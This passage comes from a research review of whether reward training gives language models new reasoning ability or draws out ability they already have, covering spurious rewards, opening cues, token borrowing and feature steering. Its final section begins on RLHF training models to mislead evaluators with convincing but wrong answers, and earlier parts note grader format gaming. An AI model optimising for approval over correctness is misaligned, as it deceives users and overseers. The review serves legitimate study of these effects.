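Qwen2.5-Math-7B's training data may also have included problems from the MATH-500 test. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, describes an experiment in which models received the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that random or incorrect rewards can switch a model that has memorised answers from reasoning to recalling them.

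A model is less likely to have memorized the answers to new problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that when Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on newly generated arithmetic problems, it improved steadily only with correct rewards. Random rewards gave unstable results, and rewards for wrong answers made performance collapse. In Shao and colleagues' tests on AIME 2025, whose questions were written after the models' training data ended, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

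Part of the gain from reward training may come from a poor starting score. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that, without any training, a prompt unrelated to the task improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 result by 19.4% over the default prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning researchers should at least show that training beats simple prompting methods before they credit it with better reasoning.

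Chen et al. (2026) offer another explanation in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They found that clipping makes a model's answers more predictable, but that predictability alone does not improve them. They also saw gains from random rewards in models outside the Qwen family. They argue that random rewards do less harm to a stronger model because it produces fewer wrong answers for them to reinforce.

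Neither memorised test problems nor the quality of the sampled answers fully explains the gains from random rewards. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) obtained gains from random rewards on newly generated school arithmetic. They also trained two versions of OLMo 2 7B, one from the end of pretraining and one from early in mid-training, on the same answers with the same random rewards. When the earlier version had written the answers, it gained 0.6 points on average and the later version gained 4.5. When the later version had written them, the earlier version gained 2.9 points and the later one 13.7. What a model has already learned must therefore affect how it responds to random rewards.

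Another experiment used random tokens in place of the questions. When the prompt still asked the model to solve a mathematics problem and show its reasoning, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. Without that instruction, no run exceeded 23%. The model can hardly have learned arithmetic from meaningless questions and random rewards, so the training must have changed how it used abilities it already had.

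These results show that reward training can greatly raise a test score without teaching the model anything about the answers. Correct rewards may still do more than that, because they worked on many models and on new problems where random rewards mostly failed.

### Reward training before pretraining is finished

Applying reward training at different points in pretraining can show what a model needs before rewards help. Mao and colleagues trained saved versions of OLMo 2 7B this way for 500 steps each. After 34 billion tokens of pretraining, neither correct nor random rewards raised the arithmetic score by more than about half a point on average. After 3.9 trillion tokens, the model still solved only 2.5% of the problems before reward training, but correct rewards added 79.5 points and random rewards added 4.3.

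Random rewards had their largest average gain, 26.8 points, on the version from five billion tokens into mid-training, mostly because four of the eight runs improved greatly. Across twelve versions from mid-training, the average effect ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points for only three. The team often shows the best run for each version, but picking it requires the correct answers, so the averages are a fairer measure of what random rewards can do.

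Base models with the same score can improve by very different amounts under reward training. Two OLMo 2 versions both solved 3.5% of the arithmetic problems, but after the same training with correct rewards, the best run for one reached 8.5% and the best run for the other 55%.

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained their own one-billion-parameter model and applied reinforcement learning at many points during pretraining. After only 4 billion tokens, correct rewards raised its GSM8K score from about 2% to about 18%. After 10 billion tokens, reward training alone matched supervised training followed by reward training on first-try accuracy, although the reward training included no worked solutions.

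Pass@32 also rose, which Bansal and colleagues call an expansion of what the model can do. When they did supervised training first, most of the gain in pass@32 came from that stage, and reinforcement learning then lowered pass@32 slightly. They suggest that the loss of variety reported elsewhere comes from the supervised stage. That can't fully explain Yue and colleagues' result, because most of their tuned mathematics models had gone straight from pretraining to reward training. The number of tries may matter more, since the curves in Yue and colleagues' study typically crossed after tens or hundreds of tries, and an experiment that stops at 32 could miss the crossing.

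The two studies of early versions seem to disagree about when reward training starts to help, since OLMo 2 7B gained nothing after 34 billion tokens of pretraining and the smaller model gained 16 points after 4 billion. But their pretraining data were very different: the larger model's was mostly web pages, while about a fifth of the smaller model's was high-quality mathematics. Bansal and colleagues also report that some early runs failed to improve, and their published figures for those versions leave out the failed runs.

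On the harder MATH problems, Bansal and colleagues found that adding 10 billion tokens rich in mathematics and reasoning to the pretraining data made the gain from reward training much larger. Quadrupling the model's size raised its score before and after reward training but barely changed the gain. They also cite a controlled study by Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), which relates the success of reward training to the base model's basic skills and the difficulty of the training problems. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) likewise found that success depends on whether the base model is already likely enough to produce the desired behaviour.

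These results are consistent with the view that reward training reweights a model's existing outputs, which means it can reinforce only behavior that the model already samples. The base model doesn't set a fixed limit, though, because a modest change in pretraining data can greatly alter what reward training achieves later.

### Longer training and a curriculum

Longer training might let a model discover solutions that were too rare to find at first. ProRL (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known argument for this. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites it as evidence that longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning can widen the range of problems a model solves. But longer training had the opposite effect on the 2,000 problems described above, so the outcome depends on more than the number of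 training steps.

One obstacle is that a problem teaches the model nothing when all its sampled answers are wrong. If a model succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that a group of $G$ answers contains both a success and a failure is

$$q = 1 - (1-p)^G - p^G$$

In a group of eight attempts, the chance of at least one success is 7.7% for a problem with a success rate of 1%, and 0.8% for a rate of 0.1%. The hardest problems therefore contribute very little to ordinary training.

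Cai and colleagues tried to make problems that were too hard for a model useful for training it. In each of three rounds, they sampled 256 answers per training problem to find out which problems the model solved easily, rarely or never. They then trained it on a teacher model's solutions to 20 to 43 of the problems it had solved rarely or never. They ended each round with reinforcement learning on a range of problems that included the hardest ones and, in most rounds, enough solvable ones to provide rewards.

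The experiments used five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three benchmarks, AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500. Training with the curriculum raised average pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 tries, by 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Counting each problem once per model, the starting models had failed all 256 tries on 538 problems. After the curriculum, the models solved 226 of these.

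Chance could account for some of the 226 newly solved problems. A model that fails a problem 256 times in a row may still have a success rate of up to 1.2% on it, so it might have succeeded in another 256 tries without any training. But chance would also have led to failures on problems the starting models had solved, and only 38 of those went unsolved afterwards, so most of the improvement is probably real.

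But rewards alone did not produce the gain, because the teacher's solutions added outside information, as in the supervised training on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Cai and colleagues do not report results for models that received only those solutions, so readers cannot tell how much of the gain came from the later reinforcement learning.

Their ordinary RLVR was also a weak comparison. It brought Qwen2.5 7B to 24.0% on MATH-500 on the first try, while the six algorithms that Yue and colleagues tested brought the same base model to about 75%. Results varied widely between models, so an average change close to zero can include large gains and large losses. Ordinary RLVR raised Qwen3 8B's pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 12.2% to 36.7%, more than the curriculum did, but it lowered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's pass@256 on MATH-500 from 73.6% to 55.4%.

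### Long solutions from better steps

In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) propose a way for rewards to produce new abilities without a teacher. As in the earlier nine-step example, the chance of solving a whole problem is the product of the chances of getting each step right. If training raises the chance of getting each of five steps right from 30% to 70%, the chance of solving the whole problem rises from 0.24% to 17%, even if the model never practises the whole problem.

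To test whether reward training adds reasoning ability or reveals it, Wang and colleagues invented symbols and rules for four algebraic systems, including one based on the moves of a Rubik's Cube. They rewarded Llama, Qwen and Gemma models for single operations only, then tested them on problems with two to five operations. They report that the trained models solved problems they could not solve before. Multiplying the success rates for the separate steps gave a good prediction of success on the whole problem, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. Some skills got worse during training, which the researchers attribute to the reward's focus on average performance.

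The result seems to conflict with Qu's experiment on five-digit strings, in which mastering each operation was not enough to solve the longer problems. Multiplying the chances of getting each step right assumes that a model will carry out the right steps in order, and Qu's models apparently didn't. Performing each step more reliably helps only if the model can also combine the steps, or if the prompt sets them out.

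Whether reward training seems to have created an ability or made an existing one more reliable depends on how many tries the model gets before that training. A model that solves a problem on 0.24% of tries has a 27% chance of solving it at least once in 128 tries and a 91% chance in 1,000. Reward training would therefore usually seem to have created the ability if the model had been given 128 tries, but not if it had been given 1,000.

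### When a solved problem counts

Lucky guesses can raise scores even on tests that are not multiple choice. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 uniformly random guesses would include the correct answer 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems each model solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the tuned model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. Guessing does not seem to explain the base models' lead, although the AIME sample was very small.

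A stricter measure counts an answer only if the reasoning is sound too. If a fraction $s$ of a model's correct answers rest on sound reasoning, its score on a single problem becomes

$$1 - (1 - s\,p)^k$$

If a base model reaches the right answer in 2% of its tries but reasons soundly in only a tenth of those cases, then in 256 tries it has a 99% chance of producing at least one correct answer and a 40% chance of producing one with sound reasoning. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that RLVR does encourage correct reasoning. Cai and colleagues count their paper among the more optimistic ones because its measure takes the reasoning into account, while Wang and colleagues group it with papers that say RLVR amplifies existing skills. Both descriptions can be right, because training could make sound reasoning more common in a model that was already capable of it.

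A change of format can also look like better reasoning when answers are graded automatically. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) used general multiple-choice tests to compare base models with versions trained on mathematics. Graders copied from public code often look for the final answer inside a box. One base model correctly answered "B) 5 m/s" and got no credit, while its tuned version put the letter B in a box and got credit.

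Across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, the tuned models scored an average of 22.5 points higher than their base models when graders accepted only boxed answers. The gain fell to 4.0 points when the grader also accepted answers in plain text, so 82% of the original gain came from format. That share was close to zero for a pair of 32-billion-parameter models, and also on GSM8K and MATH-500, where both base and tuned models already boxed nearly all their answers. Answer format therefore explains the apparent gains on unrelated tests better than it explains the dispute over mathematics.

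No number of tries $k$ marks the exact limit of a model's ability. Wang and colleagues treat a problem as out of reach if the model's success rate is below about 2.3%, and as solvable if it is at least 12.5%, or one try in eight. The lower threshold is the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate when a model fails all 128 tries. But a problem that a model solves 2% of the time would count as out of reach, even though the model would probably solve it at least once in 128 tries.

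An ability that appears once in 1,000 tries can be useful if a program can recognise the success. A team with unit tests or a proof checker needs little more than computing time to discard 999 failures, so the base model already has an ability they can use. Someone who asks for advice about a contract has no such checker and will usually read only one reply. For that person, reward training that raises the success rate from 0.1% to 50% provides something they could not have had before. Both descriptions can apply to the same model, so a claim about new ability needs to state the number of tries and how correct answers are recognised.

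### Why the results differ

The main experiments differ in more than their results:

| Experiment | Starting models | Help beyond automatic rewards | Most tries | Effect with the most tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues | Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 | None | 1,024 | Usually fewer problems solved |
| Bansal and colleagues | A small model during pretraining | None | 32 | More problems solved |
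| Cai and colleagues | Five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters | 20 to 43 teacher solutions per round | 256 | More problems solved on average |

The gain from reward training depends partly on how much room a model has to improve. Qwen2.5 7B could already solve 96.2% of MATH-500 in 256 tries, so training could have raised that figure by at most 3.8 percentage points. A model trained on only a few billion tokens has far more room to improve. Its pass@32, the share of problems it solves at least once in 32 tries, can rise because reward training makes very rare solutions less rare. That rise is still consistent with reweighting solutions the model could already produce.

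Whether reward training adds reasoning ability also depends on the training problems. Rewarding single steps, or using problems that gradually get harder, can help a model reach long solutions. Repeated practice on one small set of problems mainly reinforces whatever already works on that set. Experiments that use teacher solutions do not test whether rewards alone are enough to add ability.

For mathematics and code, the evidence supports a moderate version of Yue and colleagues' conclusion. Short reward training mostly helps a strong base model produce more reliably the solutions it could already find in a few hundred tries. This does not hold for all reinforcement learning, because models that started weaker or practised the necessary steps have gained abilities when measured with a fixed number of tries.

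Almost all of this evidence comes from open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Bansal and colleagues say that testing their findings at the scale of the largest models is essential future work. OpenAI compared GPT-4 with its base model on exams in 2023. But for the systems that proved research-level theorems in 2026, no leading laboratory appears to have published a comparison with the base model that allows many tries per problem. The proofs show that the finished systems can do the work. To find out how much of that ability came from rewards, a laboratory would have to give the base model the same problems, tools and amount of computing, which outsiders can't do without access to that model.

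## Which words and which internal features change

With open models, researchers can run a base model and its reward-trained version on the same text and see where their probabilities differ. They can also copy a word or an internal signal from the trained model into the base model and measure how much of the improvement this reproduces. On some tests, copying two tokens is enough for the base model to match the trained model's performance.

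### Two tokens at the start of a reply

Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, noticed a pattern in how the base model Olmo-3-7B answered MATH-500 problems. Half of its correct answers began with a full stop and a blank line, but only 14% of its wrong answers did. (The prompt ended without a full stop, so the model often supplied one.) To find out whether the opening affects the answer, they split the probability of a reply into two factors:

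$$\Pr(\text{reply} \mid x) = \Pr(c \mid x) \times \Pr(\text{rest} \mid x, c)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $c$ is the opening and "rest" is everything after it. In *prefilling*, a researcher writes the opening and the model continues from it. The model's parameters stay the same, and the result depends only on the second factor.

They looked for good openings without using any correct answers. First they listed the 20 openings of one or two tokens that the model was most likely to produce on 100 training problems. For each opening, they then sampled 16 continuations on each of 30 problems and measured how much the final answers varied:

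$$H = -\sum_a \hat p_c(a \mid x)\, \log_2 \hat p_c(a \mid x)$$

where $\hat p_c(a \mid x)$ is the share of the 16 continuations that ended in answer $a$. $H$ is 0 if all 16 agree and 1 if they split evenly between two answers. The opening with the lowest average $H$ became the model's *opening cue*. Agreement is an imperfect guide, since a model can give the same wrong answer 16 times, but it worked well here. When the team tried 500 openings for Olmo-3-7B, the best one beat the chosen cue by only 1.1 percentage points.

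For Olmo-3-7B, the search found a cue consisting of a full stop, a blank line and the word "Okay". It raised the model's first-try score on MATH-500 from 42% to 78%. A version trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model scored 75%. For Qwen3-14B, the cue was "Alright" and a comma, and the score rose from 72% to 87%, about the same as after reinforcement learning.

In one problem, the 834 students who take music make up two thirds of a school, and the model has to find the total number of students. When the reply began with a new line and the word "Answer", Olmo-3-7B immediately gave the wrong answer, 1002. When the reply began with the cue, the model worked through the problem in 335 tokens and reached the correct answer, 1251.

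Longer replies alone don't explain the gain. The cue increased Olmo-3-7B's average reply from 4,800 to 6,700 tokens, but some other openings led to replies about twice that length and scored lower than no cue. An unusual opening isn't enough either. When the team put a random token after the blank line, scores ranged from 33% to 47%.

Wang and colleagues found no effective cue for Llama 3.1 8B. The best cue for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which already tends to write out its solutions, added about three points. The cue also replaces only a simple kind of post-training. The finished Olmo 3 assistants of the same size, which went through several more stages, scored 92% and 96% without the cue.

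### What training does to the opening

Reinforcement learning makes these openings more common. In Wang and colleagues' own training runs, the probability of the cue rose from 0.14 to 0.65 for Olmo-3-7B and from 0.04 to 0.58 for Qwen3-14B. The team also compared each trained model with its base model at every position in a reply, giving both the same preceding text. The two models' probabilities differed most at the first two tokens and only slightly after that.

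Small differences spread over thousands of tokens could still add up, so the team had one model write the opening and the other continue:

| Model that wrote the opening | Model that continued | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 41.7% |
| Base | Reward-trained | 43.7% |
| Reward-trained | Reward-trained | 75.1% |
| Reward-trained | Base | 77.7% |

The reward-trained model lost almost all of its lead when it continued the base model's openings. On these problems, therefore, nearly the whole gain from training came from starting the reply differently, not from better reasoning after the opening.

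The trained model's habit also depended on the prompt used in training. After reinforcement learning, a 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 scored 89.7% with that prompt, and adding the cue made no difference. With another prompt that also asked for step-by-step reasoning, it scored only 54.3%, and a cue raised this to 92.4%. Testing with the second prompt alone would have greatly underestimated the model's ability.

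Whether a model refuses a request also depends on how its reply begins.

### Turning "chicken" into a cue

The word "Okay" contains no mathematical advice, so its effect must come from what tends to follow it in the training data. In Olmo 3's mid-training data, 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces begin with "Okay".

To test this explanation, Wang and colleagues repeated a shorter version of Olmo-3-7B's mid-training, with 10 billion tokens, after replacing "okay" with "chicken" throughout the data. They kept the starting weights, data order and random seed the same. With the original data, the model scored 2.4% on MATH-500 when its reply began with "Chicken". On one factorisation problem, it wrote a different problem about chicken nuggets instead of answering the one given. With the edited data, it scored 37.2% and solved the factorisation problem. In other contexts, it still used "chicken"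 for the bird or the food.

"Okay" also still worked as a cue, scoring 38.3%, even though the mid-training data no longer contained the word. The model had almost stopped producing it unprompted (the probability was about one in two million), but it still reasoned when the researchers supplied the word. The cue had already improved accuracy before mid-training, so the model must have learned part of the association earlier.

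A further edit, which replaced the label "Question:" with "Okay," in short quiz-style documents, removed the effect. The model then responded to the cue by writing another question, and its score fell to 0.2%.

Instructions in the prompt can work in the same way. After the team replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" in the mid-training data, the model scored 17% with the prompt "Think duck duck goose", up from 6% with the unedited data. The model trained on the edited data scored 15% with "Think step by step". A model may therefore follow a familiar instruction partly because of the text that came after it in training, and less because of what the words mean. But the scores are low, and the experiment does not show that this is true of more detailed instructions.

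### Borrowing one token in twenty-five

The opening explains much less on harder problems, according to Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. They used all 120 problems from the AIME competitions of 2022 to 2025 and a smaller model, Qwen3-4B. Reinforcement learning raised its first-try score from 10.0% to 19.3%. For each change they made to the base model, they calculated the share of this gain that it recovered:

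$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{score after the change} - \text{base score}}{\text{reward-trained score} - \text{base score}}$$

The trained model nearly always began its answers with "Alright". Making the base model start with this word raised its score to 13.2%, an increase equal to 35% of the gain from training. The 35% is a rough estimate, because the base model's score varied by about two points between runs, and starting with "Alright, I" gave only 11.6%.

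Zhang and colleagues then compared the base and trained models' most probable next tokens at every position in the reply, given the text so far. If the tokens matched, the program sampled a token from the base model as usual. If they differed, it used the trained model's token. The program made this substitution at about 4% of positions, and the score rose to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain from training.

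Some of this success is built into the method, which uses the trained model's choice whenever the two models disagree about the most likely token. The replies averaged about 6,200 tokens, so 4% is still roughly 250 tokens from the trained model per reply, and each of them could influence all the text that followed. The experiment does show that the base model can write the other 96% itself.

The choice of token also mattered. In one comparison, the team used the "Alright" opening and the same rule for finding disagreements, but inserted the base model's own most probable token at those points, and the score was 14.7%. With the same opening, the trained model's tokens added 5.2 points to the score from the opening alone, more than the opening had added.

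Most of these tokens look unremarkable. The team examined 38 successful replies to problems that the base model had failed 16 times in a row. About three quarters of the 9,099 replacements that changed the text were ordinary words, often just a different phrasing. Openings and words of hesitation or rechecking, such as "Wait", made up less than 3%. In one reply, the trained model inserted "Wait" after a total, and a check for double counting followed.

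Simple rules could not imitate the trained model's use of "Wait". The trained model wrote the word about six times per reply, but forcing the base model to write it after certain formulas cut its score to 4.5%. A fixed rule adds the word whether or not there is anything to check, and can interrupt reasoning that was going well.

Borrowing tokens also preserved more variety than using the trained model alone. With 256 tries per problem, the combination solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the base model, although its lead over the base model could be due to chance. The combination needs both models to run at every step, so it is useful for locating the gain but not as a low-compute substitute for training.

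### Making likely replies likelier

If reinforcement learning only strengthened whatever the base model already found likely, it should be possible to get the same result without any rewards. Karan and Du proposed a method for this in 2025, called *power sampling*. It draws replies from a sharpened version of the base model's distribution:

$$p_\alpha(y \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{y'} p_{\text{base}}(y' \mid x)^{\alpha}}$$

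With $\alpha = 4$, a reply that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable. Power sampling compares whole replies, whereas lowering the temperature sharpens the choice of each token without accounting for the tokens that follow. There are too many possible replies to add up their probabilities, so the program repeatedly rewrites part of a reply and keeps or rejects the new version by comparing the probabilities.

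The formula is also a special case of reward reweighting, with the base model's own log-probability as the reward and $1/\beta = \alpha - 1$. It favours probable replies whether they are right or wrong, so it can be used to test whether a preference for likely replies can replace a reward for correct ones.

Zhang and colleagues found that power sampling did not consistently improve Qwen3-4B's scores on the AIME problems. On the 2024 problems, the model scored 9.6% with power sampling and 10.0% with ordinary sampling. On the 2025 problems, it scored 13.8% with power sampling, which was better than ordinary sampling but about the same as always choosing the most probable token. A variant that sharpened only selected parts of the reply scored 9.8% on all 120 problems, slightly below the base model's 10.0%.

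It did better on MATH-500, where it recovered 18% to 27% of the gain from reinforcement learning for three base models. According to Zhang and colleagues, Karan and Du had reported results close to those of reward training on that test. The method also has trouble with long replies. On AIME, the share of replies without a final answer rose from 12% to 22%, and more replies ended in repetition. A better sampler or a higher length limit might recover more of the gain.

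### Why the opening matters more in one study than in the other

Difficulty is one likely reason. Wang and colleagues also tested Olmo-3-7B on harder problems, and their scores can be converted into the same measure of recovery:

| Test | Base model | With the cue | Reward-trained | Share of gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 42.2% | 77.9% | 75.0% | 109% |
| AMC 2023 | 30.9% | 59.5% | 66.2% | 81% |
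| OlympiadBench | 24.7% | 36.5% | 41.6% | 70% |
| AIME 2025 | 11.8% | 22.7% | 30.0% | 60% |
| AIME 2024 | 12.0% | 23.3% | 35.2% | 49% |

The cue accounts for less of the gain on benchmarks where the trained model scores lower. On AIME 2024 it recovers about half of the gain, fairly close to the 35% that Zhang and colleagues found.

But difficulty can't be the whole explanation. On the same AIME 2024 problems, Qwen3-14B rose from 10.1% to 30.0% with its cue, while the reward-trained version scored 26.6%. One possible reason is that this version had fairly light training, with 300 steps on the MATH training problems and replies of at most 4,096 tokens, which would make its score easier for a cue to match. Results for Qwen3-4B suggest that the training matters. The model scored 14.8% on AIME 2024 after Wang and colleagues' training, and 23.1% after Zhang and colleagues trained it on a different,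 larger set of competition problems.

The cue may also have been a poor choice for the smaller model. Zhang and colleagues copied "Alright" from their trained model, but Wang and colleagues searched for an opening for Qwen3-4B and found "To determine". On MATH-500, opening with that phrase recovered about 81% of the gain from their own training.

Wang and colleagues also allowed longer replies, up to 31,744 tokens, compared with 8,192 for Zhang and colleagues. An opening that leads to long deliberation is less useful if the reply is cut off before the answer. On MATH-500, however, Olmo-3-7B's cue helped even with a limit of about 1,000 tokens. Neither team varied the model, the training, the cue and the limit one at a time, so these are only possible explanations. Together, the results suggest that a good opening is enough for many problems the base model can already solve fairly often, and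 that harder problems also depend on choices later in the reply.

### A dictionary for the model's internal state

Similar replies could still come from different computations, so some researchers look inside the network. At every token, each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, called its activations. A *sparse autoencoder* translates this list into a small number of active *features*, each of which ideally stands for something a person can recognise, such as the end of a paragraph:

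$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations and $z$ gives the strength of each feature. TopK keeps the $k$ strongest features and sets the others to zero. Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ to make the reconstruction $\hat h$ as close to $h$ as possible.

If researchers trained a separate autoencoder for each version of a model, feature 500 in one would have nothing to do with feature 500 in another. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning*, therefore trained one shared dictionary on activations from the starting model and all its versions during reinforcement learning. It contained 12,288 features, of which 32 could be active at once. They could then follow each feature through training by the change in its average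 strength:

$$\Delta_f = \bar z_f(\text{end of training}) - \bar z_f(\text{start of training})$$

Most of the change was in about ten features near the network's output. The features that grew stronger responded to arithmetic symbols, the edges of formulas and the breaks between steps. Those that grew weaker responded more to the things and units in a problem, and to connecting text. The main measurements come from the last token of the prompt, just before the reply begins, so they may capture changes in how the model starts an answer better than changes in its later reasoning.

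This experiment started with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already gone through instruction tuning. The result therefore shows what reinforcement learning adds to a tuned model, not what all of post-training adds to a base model.

### Right answers and answers in the right place

Du and colleagues rewarded the model only if its answer was correct and stood inside a special wrapper. They then graded it in two ways. Strict grading used the same rule as the reward, and lenient grading accepted a correct answer wherever it appeared. They also tried to reproduce the effect of training by *steering*, which means adding the directions of the strengthened features to the starting model's activations:

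$$h' = h + \gamma \sum_{f \in S} d_f$$

where $S$ is the set of strengthened features, $d_f$ is the direction that belongs to feature $f$, and $\gamma$ sets the dose.

| Version | Strict | Lenient | Replies with a wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Starting model with steering | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

Strict accuracy is roughly lenient accuracy multiplied by the share of replies with a wrapper. If training had changed only how often replies have a wrapper, this estimate would have risen from 2.5% to 14.7%. It actually rose to 16.4%, so the wrapper accounts for about 87% of the rise. The changes in lenient accuracy are small enough to be due to chance.

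According to the abstract, steering recovers about 80% of the gain from reinforcement learning, and training therefore mainly draws out existing abilities. In this test, steering recovered more than 80% of the gain under strict grading, but it mostly reproduced a habit of putting answers where the grader checks for them. This result is weak evidence about reasoning, because training had barely improved the reasoning.

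Longer training had a larger effect. After 2,000 further steps, lenient accuracy had risen from 30.0% to 40.8%, and 98% of replies had the wrapper. The formatting came first, with about 86% of the total strengthening of features complete within 50 steps. Accuracy improved more slowly, so a short experiment could miss most of the gain in reasoning.

Du and colleagues also identified features linked to arithmetic. Removing these from the trained model lowered lenient accuracy on GSM8K from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing formatting features changed it by less than one point. But strengthening the arithmetic features in the starting model added only about 6 points, compared with about 34 from training. These features stay active throughout the trained model's replies but fade during the starting model's. Adding the same direction at every token apparently can't replace a computation that has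 to adapt as the solution develops.

### Features that appear during training

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports that some training problems bring out reasoning features that others do not. The experiment grouped problems by whether Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved them in all ("easy"), some ("medium") or none ("hard") of eight tries, then trained a separate copy of the model on each group.

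The study counted a feature as emerging if it became much more closely associated with words typical of reasoning during training on one group of problems but not on the other two. It found 35 such features for hard problems, 5 for easy ones and 4 for medium ones.

More new features did not mean better answers. The model trained on hard problems scored 65.0% on MATH-500, against 72.2% for one trained on all the problems, and medium problems helped most overall. When correct answers are very rare, a large share of them may be correct by accident. In one case, the model earned a reward for answering 40 to a geometry problem with no reasoning. In another, the problem asked for the total cost of pills taken over 14 days, which was $574, but the answer key wrongly gave the cost for one day, $41, and rewarding that answer teaches the model to misread the question.

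A feature labelled "emerging" may already have existed in the base model. The dictionary came from a model that had already finished reinforcement learning, and the test was for a rising association with reasoning words, so a feature that the base model used rarely, or for something else, could pass. The result should still be weighed against Du and colleagues' finding that formatting dominates, because the difficulty study examined a middle layer and followed features through the reasoning. A change in how the model works is more likely to be visible there than in the last layers before a reply begins. Du and colleagues designed a separate test, with features known in advance, of whether reinforcement learning can create new ones, but they report no results from it.

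### Learning when to check, and learning how

A model might already be able to check a result or go back a step, but seldom do so at the right moment. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the ability to carry out such steps from the ability to choose when to use them. They compared nine base models with "thinking" versions trained to write out long reasoning.

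The researchers first used small autoencoders to sort the sentences in each thinking model's reasoning into between 5 and 15 categories, such as setting a subgoal or checking a result. For each category, they trained a vector that pushes the base model towards that kind of step when added to its activations. Then, as the base model wrote, a program checked whether its next token differed from the thinking model's. When it did, the program used the thinking model's activations to pick a category and added the matching vector, but the base model still chose the words.

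For the four pairs in which the thinking model came from reinforcement learning alone, this hybrid recovered about 76% of the difference in mathematics scores by steering only 5% to 12% of the tokens. For four models trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, it recovered only 11% on average. Recovery still differed between the two groups when models of the same size were compared.

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it can already perform, while training on another model's reasoning adds new kinds of steps. The first claim fits Zhang and colleagues' results, in which fixed rules failed and a "Wait" helped only in the right place. But the hybrid contains information that did not come from the base model, because the trained model had to run alongside the base model to determine the timing, and the vectors were learned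 from the trained model's tokens.

The second half is less certain, because low recovery might mean either that the DeepSeek-R1 examples taught new steps or that a handful of vectors was too crude to bring out steps the base model already had. Recovery was close to zero for the two smallest of these pairs and 15% to 20% for the two largest, so the size of the base model also matters.

Knowing when to check is also an ability. A person who knows every rule of algebra but never notices a mistake will fail many exams. If no practical prompt makes the base model check reliably when it should, a model that does has gained an ability, even if the base model could already carry out each step.

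### When the base model has already seen the reasoning

These experiments all treat the base model as the state before reasoning training, but Olmo 3's mid-training data already contains a large amount of written-out reasoning. Wang and colleagues warn that this may make their cues especially strong, because the reasoning traces repeatedly pair similar openings with reasoning. SmolLM3, the other model whose training data they edited, had also been trained on such traces.

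Wang and colleagues do not say which models produced the traces that begin with "Okay". But o4-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning, wrote some of Olmo 3's thinking traces. So at least some of what the Olmo base model learned to imitate probably came from reward training on another model.

This makes it harder to tell which training stage an ability came from. When a cue makes Olmo-3-7B reason as well as its reward-trained version, some of that ability may have started as a behavior that reward training strengthened in a different model, which then generated training examples for Olmo. If Venhoff and colleagues are right that such examples can add new kinds of reasoning steps, part of what looks like elicitation in Olmo is the reappearance of steps it learned in mid-training.

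Comparing a model with its own base version can't separate these sources. Researchers would have to repeat the same reinforcement learning from weights saved before mid-training, or from weights mid-trained on data without the traces. They would also have to check the earlier data, because the "Okay" cue already helped Olmo-3-7B before mid-training began, and the experiments do not show which documents produced this effect.

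## Sounding right and being right

In most comparisons between base and tuned models, researchers had an answer key. People who use an assistant rarely have one, and the people whose preferences train a reward model often don't either. Without one, they have to judge a reply by how it reads. Post-training can therefore raise a model's apparent understanding by making its replies more accurate or by making them more convincing.

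### Correctness, approval and the training score

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three rewards for the same reply:

- $R^*$ is correctness, as experts with unlimited time would judge it.
- $R^{\text{human}}$ is the approval of an individual evaluator with limited time.
- $R^{\text{train}}$ is the score that training raises. It usually comes from a reward model that imitates human approval.

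If people tend to accept wrong answers that come with assertive arguments, a reward model trained on their choices will probably favour those answers too. Training can then raise both $R^{\text{train}}$ and $R^{\text{human}}$ while $R^*$ stays the same.

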